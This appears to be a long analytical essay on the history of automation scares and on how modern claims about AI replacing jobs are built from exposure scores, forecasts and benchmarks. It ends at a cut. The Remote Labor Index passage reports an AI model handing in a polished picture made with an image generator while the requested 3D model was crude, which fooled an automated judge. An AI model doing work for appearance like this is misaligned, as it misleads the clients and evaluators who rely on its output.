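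The signers predicted that the private sector would create no significant number of jobs and that unemployment among Black Americans would not fall substantially. Both predictions soon proved wrong. Official statistics show that private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, while unemployment among non-white workers fell from nearly 10% to between 6% and 7%. The signers had said that cybernation was making it ever harder to create enough demand, but a tax cut had begun to do so before the Vietnam War expanded. The war also helped, which is consistent with their claim that military spending was holding up employment.

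Gitlin and Hayden's organisation, Students for a Democratic Society, sent members into poor neighbourhoods to organise displaced workers. Gitlin later admitted they had failed to make a case for "the quantitative impact of cybernation".

### What the national commission concluded

Congress created a commission on automation in August 1964, when the economy was already booming, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. The commission's fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

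In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea of a sharp break in technical progress. Output per hour of work in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Much of this acceleration came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%.

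The commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. Unemployment rises when

growth in output < growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − decline in hours per worker

The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year across the whole economy and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3%. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.4% a year to keep unemployment steady, which was faster than the economy had usually sustained. The commission thought the government could achieve this through taxes and spending. Recent experience supported this view, since unemployment had fallen from 5.1% when Congress created the commission to 4.0% when it finished its work, even though technology kept advancing.

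The commission also had evidence against the theory that machines had made uneducated workers unemployable. If so, a boom should have helped them least. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with employers hiring from the front. Education affects a person's place in it, but total demand determines how far back employers go.

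The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," but it took the loss of those jobs seriously. Agricultural employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left went from rural poverty to an urban ghetto. The commission recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people no one else would hire. Reuther and the other union members of the commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

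### Resnikoff's thesis

Resnikoff, who worked as a UAW organiser before publishing *Labor's End*, thinks both the enthusiasts and the worriers had accepted management's description of what was happening. In University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he calls automation "above all, an argument, not a technology". He calls this argument the automation discourse, the belief that technical progress and the disappearance of human labour are the same thing. Braverman and Noble had already written about machines as a means of controlling workers. Resnikoff adds that talk about machines can serve the same purpose, even where the machines do little that is new.

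He attributes the timing to the strength of the unions, since federal law had required employers to bargain with them from 1935. A union can object when a manager orders people to work faster. But if progress simply requires the faster pace, there seems to be nothing to object to, and the two sides can only discuss how to look after the people left behind.

This fits what the UAW asked for. Harold Robins (1955) reviews the union's programme in *Automation – Menace or Promise?*, an article in a Trotskyist magazine. The demands he lists are about retraining, income and a share of productivity gains, not the speed of the machines or who chooses them. Still, the union took these demands to employers, so the talk of automation did not end bargaining and at most narrowed its scope.

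### Speed-up in the car plants

Resnikoff's best evidence comes from workers. Charles Denby, who had worked in car plants since 1926, described automation arriving at Chrysler in *Workers Battle Automation* (1960), a special issue of the newspaper he edited. He recalled that workers used to see the time-study man once a year and now saw him forty times a day. Before automation, people who met their quota early could rest for a few minutes each hour, but now the company timed the job to the last second. On one line Denby wanted a drink from a fountain a few feet behind him, but each time he put down his welding torch, the buzzer sounded for the next job. About 350 men had twelve minutes to share two washrooms.

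Denby says that the skilled men who looked after the machine (the electrician, the repair man and the machinist) took their time and nobody shouted at them, while the people who had to keep up with its output were "slaving and sweating".

Other workers said similar things. Resnikoff's essay *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder*, published by Zocalo Public Square, quotes one who told an interviewer in the 1950s, "All Automation has meant to us is unemployment and overwork." Testimony like this is good evidence that work intensified in these plants, but weaker evidence of how common the experience was, because it comes largely from militants and their newspapers. It also does not support the claim that the machines replaced nobody, since the worker complained of unemployment as well as overwork.

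### More computers and more clerks

Offices are Resnikoff's main example of automation that increased the number of workers. Managers bought computers hoping to employ fewer clerks, partly because they feared clerks would join unions. By his figures, clerical employment doubled from 4.5 million in 1947 to 9 million in 1956, and it kept growing until the 1980s. Computers could process information quickly, but people still had to type it onto punched cards. One manager complained in the late 1950s that he had as many clerks as before and that paperwork was "breaking all records".

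Few businesses had a computer before the mid-1950s, so computers can hardly have caused the doubling. The later growth is more relevant. It refutes the forecast that computers would soon replace most office workers, but it doesn't show that computers saved no labour. If the manager had as many clerks as before but more paperwork, each document took less work, and the output effect may have kept the clerks employed.

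Resnikoff's argument is better supported on the quality of the jobs. Mary Roberge, who worked for a Massachusetts insurance company in the 1950s, spent her days stamping, punching and filing cards for $47.50 a week, with strict limits on bathroom breaks. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* cites a federal study from the 1960s in which 70% of the new automated jobs at a large bank were low-rated. One bank cut the average pay of certain clerks by 22%.

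### The myth of Black obsolescence

Resnikoff finds an older version of the automation discourse in American racism. In 1860 Thomas Ewbank, a former US Commissioner of Patents, published a pamphlet arguing that machines would end slavery. He believed that civilisation needed somebody to do exhausting, unthinking work, and that Black people were naturally suited to it. In his view, steam engines would make their labour unnecessary, and they would then need improvement to have any place in industrial society.

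Resnikoff calls this the myth of Black obsolescence. It was false even as a description of the work that Black people did. In New Orleans, about half of working Black men practised skilled trades by mid-century. Employers later kept Black workers out of many skilled jobs and then cited their lack of skill. Machines did not relieve them of the worst work either. At a foundry in Birmingham, Alabama, where most workers in one department were Black, managers installed an assembly line in 1930. Hosea Hudson, who worked there, recalled that output quadrupled but wages did not keep up.

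Resnikoff argues that after the war, managers extended the myth to industrial workers of every race. Some Black radicals accepted it too. James Boggs, a Detroit car worker who signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, thought that automation would soon make Black labour expendable, and that this exclusion would make Black Americans the leaders of a revolution. Martin Luther King Jr. and the union leader A. Philip Randolph instead demanded better jobs and more power for workers.

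The usual remedy was training. Reformers offered it to freed slaves in the late nineteenth century, and the federal programme of 1962 offered it to the unemployed. About 600,000 people completed courses under the programme, but a 1968 report found no evidence that it had appreciably lowered unemployment. Ralph Helstein, president of the meatpackers' union, said a similar scheme at the meat company Armour left people "unemployed at a higher level of skill". In 2019, a report by the consultancy McKinsey predicted that automation would hit Black workers hardest and recommended "reskilling".

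The commission, however, cited studies in which the economic returns to training covered its cost. Both findings can be right, because training can be a good investment for the trainee even if it does little to fix a shortage of jobs. If there are 95 jobs for 100 people, a course may move one person from the back of the queue to the middle, but five people will still be out of work.

The history of the myth helps explain why training is such a popular remedy, since training requires workers to change and leaves employers' decisions alone. That history does not show that McKinsey's forecast is wrong. A forecaster can expect Black workers to lose the most jobs because employers have confined them to vulnerable ones, without believing they are unfit for other work. In 1966, for example, the commission calculated that non-white workers' unemployment rate would be more than five times the national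 rate by 1975 if they kept only their existing share of each occupation, and it blamed discrimination as well as poor schooling.

### Tilly's objection

Tilly, a professor of urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with Resnikoff about speed-up but thinks he badly underrates the effect of machines. Tilly calculates in Catalyst that inflation-adjusted output per American manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and more than doubled again by 1997. Some of this increase reflects harder work and a shift from making clothes to making microchips. But it is hard to believe that people in 1997 were working several times as hard as people in 1947.

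Tilly also argues that if operators still had to connect each telephone call by hand, either people would make far fewer calls or a huge share of the world's workforce would be operators. He points to small modern steel mills and open-pit coal mines that greatly reduced the labour needed per ton, at least for lower grades of product.

Resnikoff concedes in his conclusion that machinery could reduce the labour needed to make things. He also tests recent claims against American productivity growth, which he argues should have risen if machines were taking over people's work. It was about 60% lower between 2005 and 2018 than between 1998 and 2004. The test is reasonable, but applying it to the post-war decades weakens his case, because productivity grew unusually fast then.

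Even Denby's account contains evidence of displacement. In one Chrysler department, a shift needed 950 men for the 1955 model and 450 for the 1958 model, and the 450 produced more. Output per man therefore at least doubled, by a factor of 950 ÷ 450 ≈ 2.1. Suppose, generously to Resnikoff, that the men had gone from eight hours a day to ten and were working 30% harder in each hour. That would explain a factor of

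1.25 × 1.3 ≈ 1.6

and leave a further factor of about 1.3 for better machines, or for work that Chrysler had moved elsewhere. Speed-up and overtime could thus account for most of the change, but probably not all of it.

Enthusiasts and unions both mistakenly generalised from the most impressive machines. The UAW warned in its report on automation that one man would do the work of five. The figures quoted at the time depended heavily on how much of the production process they covered.

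| What the figure covers | Reduction in labour |
|---|---|
| A radio assembly line, cited by the UAW | 99% (from 200 workers to 2) |
| One machining unit at Nash Motors, cited by the UAW | 80% of hours |
| One Chrysler department, 1955–58, described by Denby | 53% of workers on a shift |
| Direct labour at Ford, according to a company spokesman | 25–30% |
| All US manufacturing, per unit of output over ten years | About 23% |

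The last row follows from the commission's figure of 2.6% annual growth in manufacturing productivity. The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

A weaker version of Resnikoff's thesis therefore holds. Employers did use the prestige of new technology to present faster and duller work as unavoidable, and many of their opponents believed them. But Harder's one-year rule shows that Ford also used automation to employ fewer people for a given amount of work, and the national figures show that such methods worked. Their success made the ideology of automation more convincing.

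### What a false alarm can show

Critics of AI forecasts often cite this episode, and it justifies some suspicion of such forecasts. Intelligent people across the political spectrum, many with no commercial stake, believed that mass replacement had begun when it had not. When a machine transformed one operation, they assumed it had transformed the whole industry, and they underestimated how much consumption would grow.

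It is much weaker evidence that the next forecast will fail. Resnikoff counts three waves of automation talk: the post-war one, another around 1990, and the present one. Suppose that the first two were simply false alarms and that all three are comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how often an event happens, puts the chance of a success after *n* failures at

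1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

With two failures, the chance is one in four, which is too high to ignore. The comparison between the waves is also in dispute. Like a power loom, a transfer machine could do only a narrow range of tasks, so its failure to end human work is weak evidence about software that can write, calculate and program.

The commission understood the limits of its reassurance better than many who have since cited the episode. It looked only ten years ahead and said it could not know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone. Its reassurance depended on productivity growing about 3% a year. If a new technology raised that to 8%, with a steady labour force and unchanged hours, output would have to grow 8% a year to keep unemployment from rising.

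Even growth that fast would not help workers if AI did the new work too, as Amodei fears. In the 1950s more paperwork meant more clerks, because somebody had to type it onto cards. If software can read the documents, paperwork could grow tenfold without a company hiring another clerk.

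## How today's replacement claims are put together and spread

The car workers' union was generalising from machines its members had seen when it warned that one man would do the work of five. Most of the figures that circulate today come from people who compared a description of a job with a description of a technology and judged whether the technology could do the job. The most famous figure, that 47% of American jobs are at risk, was built from 70 yes-or-no judgements of this kind.

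### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations, choosing those they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not.

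Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET ratings for things that machines did badly, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. A statistical program learned how these ratings differed between occupations labelled 1 and those labelled 0, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

To check the program, they repeatedly trained it on half of the 70 occupations and compared its predictions for the other half with the workshop's labels. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This good score shows only that the labels followed a pattern. If the workshop had been wrong about every job that involves driving, the program would have reproduced the mistake.

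Frey and Osborne then called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7, and counted everyone who worked in it. This gave 47% of about 138 million jobs, or 65 million. The rule counts every worker in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69.

The paper describes these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation and any new jobs, and adds, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." In its website summary, the Oxford Martin School, which published the paper, says simply that about 47% of US employment is at risk.

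Frey and Osborne are partly to blame, along with the people who publicised their paper, for readers taking 47% as a forecast. They wrote that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

### How 47% became 9%

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the American figure at 9%. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and used the same 70% threshold, but dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks.

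They used an international survey that asked individual workers what they did in their jobs. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then estimated how those probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education, pay, employer's size and other characteristics. They used this relationship to give each worker a separate score.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of computerisation. But Arntz and colleagues report that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which were difficult for machines. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% of them worked without either.

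The fall from 47% to 9% exaggerates how far the two studies disagree. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and a probability of 92%. All 1,000 count as high-risk. Now give the workers individual scores, with 100 of them at 80%, 600 at 60% and 300 at 40%. The average is

(0.1 × 80%) + (0.6 × 60%) + (0.3 × 40%) = 56%

The average score has fallen by well under half, but the number of high-risk jobs has fallen by nine-tenths because most workers now score just below the threshold. Much the same happened in the real data, where Frey and Osborne's scores bunched near the two extremes and the individual scores moved towards the middle.

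Some of that movement may come from the method, since statistical predictions usually vary less than the data behind them. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC applied a different algorithm to the same survey and got 38% for the United States. The 9% figure, like the 47% one, is therefore a prediction, although people who want to reassure the public often quote it as a measurement.

Among the occupations named in the dispute, the number of retail salespeople in the United States fell by more than a tenth between 2012 and 2024, and the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by about a tenth. But the number of accountants and auditors, whose work had been given a 94% probability of automation, grew by more than a fifth. Online shopping explains part of the fall in retail. Face-to-face contact was supposed to protect salespeople because it is hard to automate, but companies can sell online without it.

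### Exposure to language models

The figures quoted about large language models mostly come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces that paper's scores through later research and policy papers. *GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Its most cited finding is that 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

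The first of those numbers sounds enormous. But if all tasks take equally long, halving the time for a tenth of them saves

10% × 50% = 5%

of working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. A worker with only this much exposure is included in the 80%. The definition also does not distinguish between a worker whom AI helps and one whom it replaces.

Many tasks become exposed only if someone builds further software around the model, and researchers must decide how much to count these tasks. Suppose a support agent has 20 tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for six of them, and a chatbot connected to the company's records could do so for another eight. The agent's exposure is 30% if the eight tasks count for nothing, 70% if they count in full, and 50% if they count for half, which is the weight Eloundou and colleagues preferred. The choice of weight therefore determines whether this agent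 is counted among the workers with half their tasks exposed.

Someone also has to judge whether AI can be used for the tasks. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), researchers built one widely used index by asking 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk whether various AI applications could be used for each of 52 abilities, then scaling the results so that the average occupation scored zero. Such an index can rank occupations, but it can't measure how many jobs AI could do, because the average would be zero whether AI could do almost everything or almost nothing.

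Researchers now often use language models to rate tasks, but the ratings vary by model. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Michelle Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The three models' labels matched on only 57% to 73% of tasks, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), Henseke, Davies and colleagues used nine models to rate the same tasks in British jobs. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model used.

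The rankings were much steadier. Any two of the nine models put jobs in broadly similar order, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would be the same order. These scores are therefore reasonable evidence that AI can help more with clerks' work than with roofers', but not of what percentage of jobs AI could do, even though a percentage makes a better headline.

Clearer instructions may help models agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used different instructions, and its three models gave average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. But models trained on similar text can agree and still be wrong, and Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a bias that all the models share.

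Old scores can also be too low. The 2023 paper rated GPT-4, so a policy paper that uses those scores in 2026 describes a much weaker system than the ones employers can now buy.

### What drops out on the way to the headline

Eloundou and colleagues warned that if a list of tasks describes most jobs poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues found that those who reported the scores did not always include such warnings. Some intermediaries do. Brookings, for example, states that exposure measures "are not predictions of job displacement", and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture".

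Forecasts by executives change in the same way as they pass from one writer to another. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast, quoted earlier, covered most of the tasks in office jobs such as law and accounting. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, says he predicted that AI could displace all white-collar jobs within eighteen months. This changes "most" to "all" and tasks to jobs. The error is easy to make and unlikely to be deliberate, since the sentence comes from a passage that criticises extreme claims about AI and work.

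Reassuring claims also lose their conditions as they spread. On 2 April 2026 two outlets covered new MIT research, apparently the same study. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quoted the researchers as saying that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks they studied 80% to 95% of the time, at a minimally acceptable standard, and that the effects on jobs could be substantial. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that AI was not going to replace workers en masse. The researchers had described a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, which is a claim about the speed of change, and gradual change can still be large.

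### TechEquity's review of 28 studies

*White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), by the Californian campaign group TechEquity, examines this process by reviewing 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most. According to *AI & Jobs*, TechEquity's website about the findings, thirteen of the studies found that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, thirteen found the effect unclear, and two found that new jobs would make up for any losses.

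At least seven of the thirteen pessimistic studies used an AI model to decide whether AI could do a task. TechEquity adds that some of the most cited studies used only data from AI companies. In one example, researchers analysed people's conversations with Claude using a tool that runs on Claude. Such data are good evidence of what people ask Claude to do, but little evidence of whether the answers were useful or what the person's employer did next.

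These criticisms are fair, but the review also has weaknesses. Its pessimistic group of studies combines claims that AI has already destroyed jobs with predictions that it will, although different evidence would refute each. TechEquity also describes exposure scores as measuring whether AI could do a task as well as an expert, but the 2023 paper scored tasks by whether AI would halve the time they take, which is a less alarming test.

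TechEquity chose all 28 studies because the press cites them often, and as many of them are uncertain as pessimistic. That even split suggests that journalists have not ignored the doubts, although TechEquity says that readers are less likely to have seen the uncertain studies in a headline. Its claim could still be true if the pessimistic studies received most of the citations.

TechEquity has a stake in the answer, because a campaign to organise workers would be harder to run on the message that job losses are unavoidable. The website tells workers that in many cases "you're losing to a story being told about a machine", and that they need not wait for researchers to agree before they act. TechEquity's stake is a reason to check how it sorted the studies, and anybody can, since it lists them.

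### Why such claims spread

Misreading explains how a careful estimate becomes a bold one, but not why so many people want to repeat it. Sociologists of technology have a theory about this, called the sociology of expectations, which holds that forecasts about a technology also help shape its development. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a cycle in which engineers make a promise to attract support, and their supporters then treat the promise as a requirement. If a company raises money by saying its software will halve the cost of customer support, investors will expect it to do so, customers will budget for it, and rival companies will feel they must promise as much.

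AI investment fits the theory well. Data & Society (2026), a research institute in New York, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that backers of AI expect savings on staff to more than cover the cost of building it, if it becomes good enough to replace office workers on a large scale.

Some invented but plausible numbers show why replacement is attractive to investors. A return of 10% a year on $1 trillion is $100 billion. If replacing one office worker saves the employer $100,000 a year, and the AI company can charge half of that, it needs to replace

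$100 billion ÷ $50,000 = 2 million workers

It could also earn the money by selling something new, but the size of that market is unknown, while figures for what companies spend on wages are publicly available.

Another sociologist, Donald MacKenzie, noticed that the people who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than the people who rely on it, because the producers know how many arbitrary choices they made. Exposure scores fit this pattern well. Eloundou and colleagues doubted whether jobs break down into tasks, and that doubt weakened as other people used their scores.

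In *Imagining the Thinking Machine* (2020), Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore study how two popular science magazines covered AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s. They call AI a technological myth, meaning a story, not necessarily false, that shapes how a society thinks about a technology. They found that writers described computers in terms borrowed from the human mind and treated each shortcoming as a problem engineers would soon solve. They also argue that controversy was part of the myth, because sceptics who dispute whether machines can think keep the possibility in public view and so help to spread the idea they attack.

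The most combative account is *The AI Con* (2025) by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a mixed collection of technologies, and hype as a way of getting people to accept systems that do the work badly. They expect AI to make many jobs worse but not to take most of them, because employers will cut staff or pay because of the hype and leave others to fix the resulting problems. They group people who warn that AI could be catastrophic with its enthusiasts, since both tell the public that it is immensely powerful. They advise asking what exactly any system automates, what its inputs and outputs are, and who benefits.

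Those are good questions, and they would have quickly exposed Presto's drive-through system. The account has held up less well as a theory of AI in general. On this account, we should expect AI to fall short of its sellers' claims, but AI systems have since proved mathematical results that human experts had failed to prove for decades. Hype explains why people believed in AI's abilities before there was much evidence, but it doesn't invalidate later evidence.

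### An experiment on employers

If forecasts cause employers to act, giving them an alarming number should change their plans. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this on German tax advisers in *Beliefs about Bots*, contacting the whole profession through the official register. The advisers first guessed how much of the work in four occupations machines could do. A randomly chosen group then saw official estimates, which were mostly higher than their guesses. For tax clerks, who do bookkeeping and payroll, the official figure was 100%.

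The advisers who saw the figures raised their own estimates. They expected higher revenue and profits, and were more likely to plan staff training. But they barely raised their expectations for wage growth, and did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals. Brüll and colleagues also found no change in the firms' job advertisements.

This is evidence against the simple version of the story critique, in which a frightening statistic is enough to make managers cut jobs. But a single official figure in a survey is a much weaker influence than investors and competitors who all expect cuts. German tax firms had also struggled for years to find enough clerks, even though an official index rated the job as 100% automatable.

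The result on pay fits the critics' view better. Most fees for tax advice in Germany follow a fixed schedule, so firms expected to earn more by having each clerk serve more clients. They did not expect to share much of the gain with the clerks.

### Who gains, and the threat in wage talks

The claim that AI replaces workers helps AI sellers win customers and gives investors a reason to value those sellers highly. Consultants can charge a company to identify which of its jobs are exposed to AI, then charge it again to reorganise them. Employers can use the claim to keep wages down, which would make it profitable even where AI replaces no one.

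Simple bargaining arithmetic shows how. Suppose a worker adds *y* = $30 an hour to a firm's revenue and could earn *b* = $14 elsewhere. If they split the gain from working together equally, the wage is halfway between, at $22. Now suppose the firm could buy a machine that would earn it *m* = $6 an hour after all costs. The firm no longer needs the worker so badly, and the wage becomes

w = b + ½(y − b − m) = 14 + ½(30 − 14 − 6) = $19

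The worker loses $3 an hour. The firm makes $11 an hour by employing her and would make $6 with the machine, so it never buys the machine. A statistician looking for displacement at this firm would find none.

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) builds this mechanism into a model of the whole economy, in which the threat of automation grows in booms, just when a shortage of workers would otherwise push wages up. An earlier version, *Robots or Workers?*, used the mechanism to help explain why American wages rose so slowly in the 2010s although unemployment was very low. In that version, the option to automate also makes a vacancy more valuable to a firm, so firms advertise more vacancies, and the threat that holds down pay can encourage hiring.

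The model fits the ups and downs of the economy, but other explanations might fit them too. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019), an unpublished study of US survey data, provides a more direct test. It found lower wages in occupations that were easier to automate, even where firms had not automated them, and the effect was stronger where there were unions. That makes sense if unions had won pay above what workers could get elsewhere, because those workers had more to lose. But jobs that are easy to automate are often easy to move abroad too, so some of the effect may be due to offshoring.

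In the example, the wage depends on what both sides believe about the machine, so a convincing bluff affects it as much as a real machine would. Casilli, who studies hidden labour, calls the narrative of automation "a capitalist scare tactic". He gives the example of fast-food chains in California, which said they might replace workers with AI when the workers were demanding higher pay, although the AI at some drive-throughs turned out to rely on people in Asia.

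As the Presto case showed, though, the local worker can lose her shift either way. Employers who say that higher pay will bring in machines may be bluffing, but some do carry out the threat. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and others which found that higher minimum wages lead American manufacturers to adopt more robots. After Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, the factories most likely to respond by adopting robots were those with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs.

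Threats can also backfire by making workers less docile. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed about 4,300 American workers, who on average put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at 35%. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, what the risk was in their occupation. Workers who learned that it was higher than they had thought became more likely to say they would join a union, and wanted higher taxes and more generous benefits. They did not become more likely to say they would retrain. The union and retraining results are stated intentions, which workers may not act on.

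The experiment also shows how easily a number acquires authority. Golin and Rauh gave people figures that were averages of other workers' guesses in an earlier survey. They told one group that the figures came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. Those economists had indeed analysed the survey, but their analysis did not make the guesses more accurate.

### Does it matter who benefits?

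Critics often move from the fact that someone gains from a claim to the conclusion that the claim is false. The step is a mistake, and a little probability shows why. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will replace most support agents within five years, and then the head of an AI company says it will. If she would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise to

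(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

If she is equally likely to say this whether it is true or false, because she sells software, her statement isn't evidence and your estimate should stay at 30%. Her motive would justify a lower estimate only if it made her more likely to say this when it is false than when it is true.

Motives are also harder to identify than critics suppose. When Amodei warned of mass unemployment, he also proposed taxing companies like his own. Bender and Hanna would answer that a warning about a product's power also advertises the product, which is sometimes true. But Anthropic's head of economics has said that he does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. If both the alarming forecast and the calming one serve the company's interests, readers cannot use those interests to decide which to believe. Frey and Osborne were academics and had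 no automation products to sell.

The critics also have readers, funders and campaigns, and their claims lose conditions in the same way. On his website, Casilli claims that for each job AI supposedly makes redundant, "three more emerge", one each for the trainers, verifiers and imitators in his French study. The study listed kinds of work and did not count jobs gained or lost, so reading a three-to-one ratio into it is a mistake similar to treating an exposure score as a forecast of layoffs.

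## Does AI performance in tests carry over to paid work?

Bender and Hanna expected AI to do worse at work than its sellers claimed, and two careful studies in 2025 supported them. In one, AI slowed experienced programmers down. In the other, the best AI agent completed only one freelance project in forty. Critics still quote both results, but AI companies have since replaced the systems tested several times.

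### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers, who brought 246 tasks from mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

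The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the programmer would estimate 48.

This misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI, but the slowdown is much weaker evidence about current tools. METR ran a follow-up in February 2026, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR warned of selection effects and called its evidence on newly recruited programmers "very weak". Selection is a serious problem for this kind of experiment because it can mean that AI is measured mainly where it is least useful. Programmers who rely on AI may refuse to take part if they have to do half their tasks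 without it, or may hold back the tasks where it helps most.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The benchmark contains 240 projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*) and are worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost $600. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

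The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The index therefore no longer supports the claim that AI can do almost no freelance work, although AI still falls short on most of the projects.

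The critics were right to distrust AI systems that grade other AI systems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older AI models. When it graded newer ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model itself was crude and misshapen.

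### GDPval and the choice of tasks

A model's success also depends heavily on the kind of work in the test. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses assignments from professional occupations, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, according to Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #183*, published around the time of GPT-5.2's release. The same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

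Later GDPval results often use a different scale. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, another newsletter, reports a rating of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5 on a version called GDPval-AA v2. This is an Elo rating, as in chess, which ranks models by how they do against one another. It puts Opus 5 ahead of rival models but doesn't measure how often its work equals a professional's.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy, although AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their own 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, trading and cybersecurity. Those fields make sense for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's approach is better for studying jobs, because few people design chips. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test but did badly at software engineering, so even the best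 model's average score is a poor guide to its performance in a particular occupation.

### When a low success rate is good enough

An AI system that fails most of the time can still be worth trying. Suppose a client gives each project to AI first, inspects the result, and hires a professional only if the work is unacceptable. If the AI costs *A*, inspection costs *I*, the professional charges *H* and the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost is

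A + I + (1 − p) × H

This is less than *H*, the cost of going straight to the professional, when

p > (A + I) ÷ H

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent all of that, inspection cost $60, and a professional charged the average $600 to do the project whenever the AI failed, trying AI first would save the client money only at a success rate above 35%. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, trying AI first would cost $715 on average. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, it would cost $562, assuming the newer model needed the same budget.

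In this example, clients would have no reason to change anything while the score rose from 2.5% to 34%, and then they would all switch. Real clients and projects vary, so the change would be more gradual. But if AI improves for a while and freelancers notice no effect, that is still weak evidence that they will be safe.

### Mostly right is still a failure

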